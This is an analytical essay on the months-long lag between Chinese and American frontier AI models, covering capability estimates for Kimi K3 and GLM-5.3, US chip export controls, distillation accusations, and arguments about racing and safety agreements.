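UK AISI had warned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would match the much larger jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, provided a partial answer within weeks. On 14 August, Zhipu announced that it would hold back the model's parameters for two weeks of safety work because the model was so capable in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic then found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, the ability that had set Mythos Preview apart. They also quote a CAISI assessment of 17 September that ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight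 models in cybersecurity.

The lag is just over four months, counting from Mythos Preview's announcement on 7 April to Zhipu's. In November, a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee concluded that a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity no longer existed.

However, a model can share an ability with the leading models and still score lower. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leaders. Anthropic's position is also hard to weigh, because the company has no commercial reason to praise a rival, but a Chinese competitor that is catching up quickly strengthens the case for the policies Anthropic wants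 from Washington.

### Kimi K3, backwards and forwards

The most detailed estimate of K3's general ability comes from scaling01, who first predicted an ECI of 158.3 from K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index. After Epoch AI published early results, including the weak one on FrontierMath, a direct calculation gave 155.5. The drop of almost three points fits the suspicion of Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to popular benchmarks and made it somewhat worse elsewhere.

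K3 scored 155.5, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Fitting lines to each country's record-setting models gives a lag of about six months. The first range reflects only the choice of which neighbouring American model to compare K3 with. It leaves out the uncertainty in K3's score, whose 90 per cent interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. With the scores that Epoch AI gave American models in May, that interval implies a lag of about three to seven months.

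The forward-looking estimate is for when a Chinese model will match Mythos Preview, whose ECI scaling01 puts at about 161. Moonshot's models had been gaining 13.8 points a year and Zhipu's 16.2. At those rates, Moonshot would match it on 23 December 2026 and Zhipu on 31 December, both almost nine months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. The trend for Chinese models as a whole gives March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. Counting from K3's launch in July, the wait on Moonshot's trend would be a little over five months.

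The forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one because the leader has been improving faster. Anthropic's models had been gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview. The projections assume that every company keeps improving at its past pace, but one unusually good or bad model could make that assumption wrong. GLM-5.3 came out well before both December dates, but its reported match with Mythos Preview is in cybersecurity, not general ability.

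### What unreleased models do to the figures

The size of the lag also depends on which date is used for the American model, as Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic's staff could use a version of it from 24 February 2026, although it isn't certain that this was the version announced on 7 April. After the announcement, only selected organisations had access. The public got comparable ability on 9 June with Fable 5, which has an ECI of 160. If a Chinese model does reach that level on 23 December, the lag will be about ten months from internal use, eight and a half from the announcement and six and a half from public release.

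Withholding a model affects the two kinds of lag differently. The backward-looking lag depends on the older American model that the Chinese one has matched, so K3's lag would be the same if Mythos Preview had never existed. That lag is underestimated only if the older model, in this case GPT-5.3 Codex, was also finished long before its release. The forward-looking lag depends on the best model the leader has now. If outsiders don't know about that model, they will set the target too low and expect the follower to catch up sooner than it will.

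Score gaps depend even more on which US model they are measured against. In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but 19 behind GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in that comparison. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 lagged by eight months came from a May chart that included only publicly released models, so Mythos Preview wasn't on it.

scaling01 suspects that much of K3's apparent success came from American companies holding back stronger models because of legal uncertainty about releasing them, and estimates that their longer safety testing could add another month to the true lag. Both are guesses, since the companies rarely disclose when they finish a model. Chinese companies have delays of their own, as Zhipu's two weeks with GLM-5.3 show.

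## What the lag implies for chip export controls and for racing

US export controls require a government licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. They also cover foreign-made chips that depend on American technology and, since November 2026, chips outside China that Chinese companies rent in large numbers.

People have drawn opposite conclusions about chip export controls from a lag of months. Some think the controls have failed or even helped China. Others think they work slowly and let some chips through, or that Chinese developers have got round them by copying American models. A lag of four to eight months is compatible with all of these views, so choosing between them requires other evidence.

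### The rules in late 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded the controls unevenly since October 2022. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of it in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

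The new rule is mainly about Chinese companies renting computing power in other countries, which had let them use Nvidia chips without importing them. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of the newer B200s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Operators can't avoid the rule by splitting the chips between linked sites, and existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

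Direct sales to China have stopped too, though by Nvidia's choice. In late 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip about 18 months behind the company's best, in return for a 25 per cent tariff. In July 2026 a commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then reached $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter, but on 17 November the company announced that it was no longer shipping the chip (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

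### Did the controls fail?

Nine days after R1's release, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress, because they pushed engineers to do more with fewer chips. Kai-Fu Lee also attributed the narrowing gap to more efficient use of chips and algorithms. DeepSeek-V4's more efficient processing of long texts fits this account.

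But efficiency gains don't show that the controls helped China, because a company with more chips can use the same techniques to train a larger model. The lag also makes Chinese models look more efficient than they are, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. In an essay of 29 January 2025, shared on the forum LessWrong as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, Anthropic's chief executive guessed that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. Amodei thought DeepSeek had come close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. At his rate, anyone matching a model of that age would pay 2.2 to 3.2 times less than its developer had.

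Amodei concluded that the controls were slowing Chinese companies down. He attributed R1's closeness to o1 to a "crossover point" when training models to reason was new and still cheap, so several companies could do it well. He predicted this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone spent more (PYMNTS, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). That prediction hasn't held up well, since Chinese models were still only months behind a year and a half later. Amodei could reply that Chinese companies had rented chips and distilled American models in the meantime. That is probably true, but it makes his theory harder to test.

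Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that even very strict controls could not realistically keep the United States more than a year or two ahead, but might still be the best way to keep a narrow lead. If he is right, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for is about the most the controls could achieve.

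Allen also alleged that Huawei had used shell companies to get around export controls and obtain more than two million AI chip dies (the pieces of silicon inside a processor) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That would be enough for about a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use two dies each. He said only about 20 per cent of the advanced chips made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, were usable, though the *Financial Times* had reported 40 per cent.

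Smuggling is harder to measure. *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S* (Lim, 2025) reports that customers billed in Singapore accounted for about 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore made up only 1 or 2 per cent. This shows that most of the chips went elsewhere, but not that they went to China. American lawmakers are still investigating how officials handled a suspected diversion involving the Singapore company Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

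Renting chips may have mattered more. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. If so, the best-known Chinese success of 2026 shows that the controls had a gap, but it is weak evidence of how they affect a company that can't use that gap.

Chinese developers say that chips hold them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2 (2025) attributed the model's narrower knowledge to using less computation in training. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to research. Developers who trail have a motive to blame a shortage,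 but these statements are specific, and they fit the view that the controls limit how many models China can train and run more than how good its best model is.

### What data on computing power would show

The most useful figure would be the computing power available to each country's developers, including chips they rent abroad or smuggle. If Chinese developers had nearly as much as American ones, the controls would have failed in the plainest sense. If they had far less, the next most useful figure would be how much each side spent on training models of equal ability at the same date. A much lower Chinese figure would support the efficiency account. Similar figures would suggest that China can afford a few frontier models but not many.

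Existing estimates don't go that far. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in their dataset and China 15. But the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and it counted computers by the country they were located in, so a cluster in Malaysia rented by a Chinese company would not have counted as Chinese.

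The cost of final training runs, which developers sometimes publish, is a poor substitute. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on V3, but Allen points out that this excluded earlier research and experiments. An unnamed industry source thought that DeepSeek had probably used around 50,000 Nvidia chips, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more computing power on experiments than on final runs. They evidently still need those experiments even when they can learn from the leaders' results, so a shortage of chips probably slows them down.

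The November rule may be a better test. Moonshot has released a major model about every six months, and people familiar with the company told Reuters that it expected the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it lost all its overseas chips. One of them said that capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027 (Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*). Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and is renting more in Europe.

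Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last. If every Moonshot model were five months behind on the day of its release, roughly as K3 was, the newest one would be 11 months behind just before its successor arrived with six months between releases, and 17 months behind with 12. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese companies release models in between.

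The rule could have the opposite effect in the longer run. Experts told AFP that the restrictions were cutting China's access to chips in the short term but giving Beijing more reason to develop its own (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026).

### Distillation as a third explanation

A developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, benefits from computing power that someone else paid for. Distillation could therefore explain a short lag even if the chip controls work as intended.

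American companies' accusations have become more specific. In February 2026 OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically, and that networks of unauthorised resellers evaded its controls (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*). In September Anthropic said that nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models appeared to come from distillation campaigns, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu.

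The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee went further in their November report, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models" through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, and that American firms were helping to supply training data. The committees had classified briefings, so they may know more than they can publish. But their investigation mainly examined why American businesses use Chinese models. The company documents came from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The frontier developers that the committees consulted have an interest in the answer.

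Moonshot denied in July that K3 owed its performance to distillation and told Chinese media that its own architectural improvements were responsible, according to 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*. This does not rule out distillation, because a company can improve its architecture and distil as well. Neither Moonshot nor Zhipu responded when Reuters asked about distillation and delays in November. DeepSeek's denial in the R1 paper covers only a late stage of V3's pre-training.

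DeepSeek's R1 paper includes one of the clearest public experiments on how much distillation helps. The team trained two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0 per cent on AIME 2024, and the version trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 scored 72.6 per cent. Anthropic counted 250 times as many exchanges, so a lack of data is unlikely to have been the obstacle. However, the student in DeepSeek's experiment was much smaller than its teacher, and the team could use R1's full reasoning, which American companies usually hide, so a Chinese frontier model that learns from a slightly better American one probably gains less.

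Delays in late 2026 suggest that the gain from distillation is still considerable. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One person familiar with the matter attributed part of the delay to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026). It would have little reason to do that if distillation no longer helped. But chips became harder to get and distillation became harder to do at nearly the same time, so the release dates of GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 won't show how much each mattered.

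### Where the nine months come from

In late November several outlets reported that the lag might grow to nine months. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) mentions the figure in its headline, along with export controls, China's still-maturing chips and the crackdown on distillation.

*US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (Baig, 2026) reports that researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally in October that their lag could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if they lost all access to distillation. Baig doesn't say how the estimate became known or how the researchers arrived at it.

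The figure is therefore a conditional estimate about one cause, and it doesn't include the effect of the November chip rule. It also starts from DeepSeek's own view of its position, which was more favourable than CAISI's. DeepSeek has been accused of distillation, and if its researchers are right, the practice saves it three to six months, or between a third and two-thirds of the lag it would otherwise have.

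### Eight months in task length

Whether a lag of months is short depends on how fast AI is improving. The evaluator METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. In March 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and in January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months.

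If the length of tasks that models can finish doubles every four months, an eight-month lag is two doublings, or a fourfold difference. When the best American model can finish tasks that take a person 16 hours, the best Chinese model can finish tasks that take four. In general, the ratio is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

| Lag | Ratio if length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if length doubles every 7 months |
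|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |

So a constant lag means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. The calculation assumes that a lag measured on other tests also holds for long tasks. DeepSeek V4's weak results in long cybersecurity exercises suggest that the true difference on such tasks may be larger.

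### Arguments about racing

American officials, including David Sacks, most often use the short lead as a reason not to slow down. Vice-President JD Vance made this case in a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times*, asking what would happen if the United States paused and China did not. The argument assumes that safety measures take months, and that China would use those months to overtake the United States. Anthropic argues that Washington can lengthen the lead by restricting chips and distillation, which would allow time for caution. Many safety measures, such as outside testing before release, may also take weeks at most.

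Others think a lead of this size is too short to be of much use for safety. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that an international agreement might allow about a decade of safety work and a determined American government one to three years, while a single company using its own lead would have only months. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect superintelligence to be fatal whoever builds it, so the size of the lead hardly matters to them. The case for an agreement depends on the premise that making advanced AI safe will take longer than the lead lasts. The usual reply is that China might refuse or cheat, so an agreement would also need a way to check how both countries use their data centres.

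In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer consider how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down without a deal. That depends on where Chinese progress comes from. Some of it comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The rest depends on the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the use of American models in research. If China relies mostly on the United States, its progress would slow when American progress did.

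If the United States stopped completely and China continued at the former American pace, a lead of eight months would last eight months. At half that pace it would last 16 months, and at a quarter, 32. The main objection to this estimate is that nobody knows how much of China's progress is home-grown. Moonshot's account of K3 implies that the share is large, while the House report implies that it is small. The share may also rise as the United States cuts off China's access to chips and distillation. The measures that lengthen the lead would then also make China's remaining progress less dependent on what American companies do.

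Eric Schmidt argues that a lead of even a few months could be decisive. In a 2025 TED talk he described two rivals on the way to superintelligence, one six months behind the other. The leader would have a million AI programmers improving its systems, so its progress would keep accelerating and the follower would never catch up. Amodei's essay also raised the possibility that a temporary lead could become lasting once AI helps build better AI. For that to happen, the leader's gains from automated research must grow faster than rivals can copy them. Lags since 2023 don't show the leader pulling away in this manner, and Zhipu took only about four months to match Mythos Preview's best-known cyber ability. But the argument concerns a stage of automation that may only be starting, so past lags are limited evidence against it.

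A rival that believed Schmidt's argument would also have a strong reason to interfere before it was too late. Schmidt made this point himself in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They expected states to sabotage any project that seemed about to give a competitor lasting dominance, starting with cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres.
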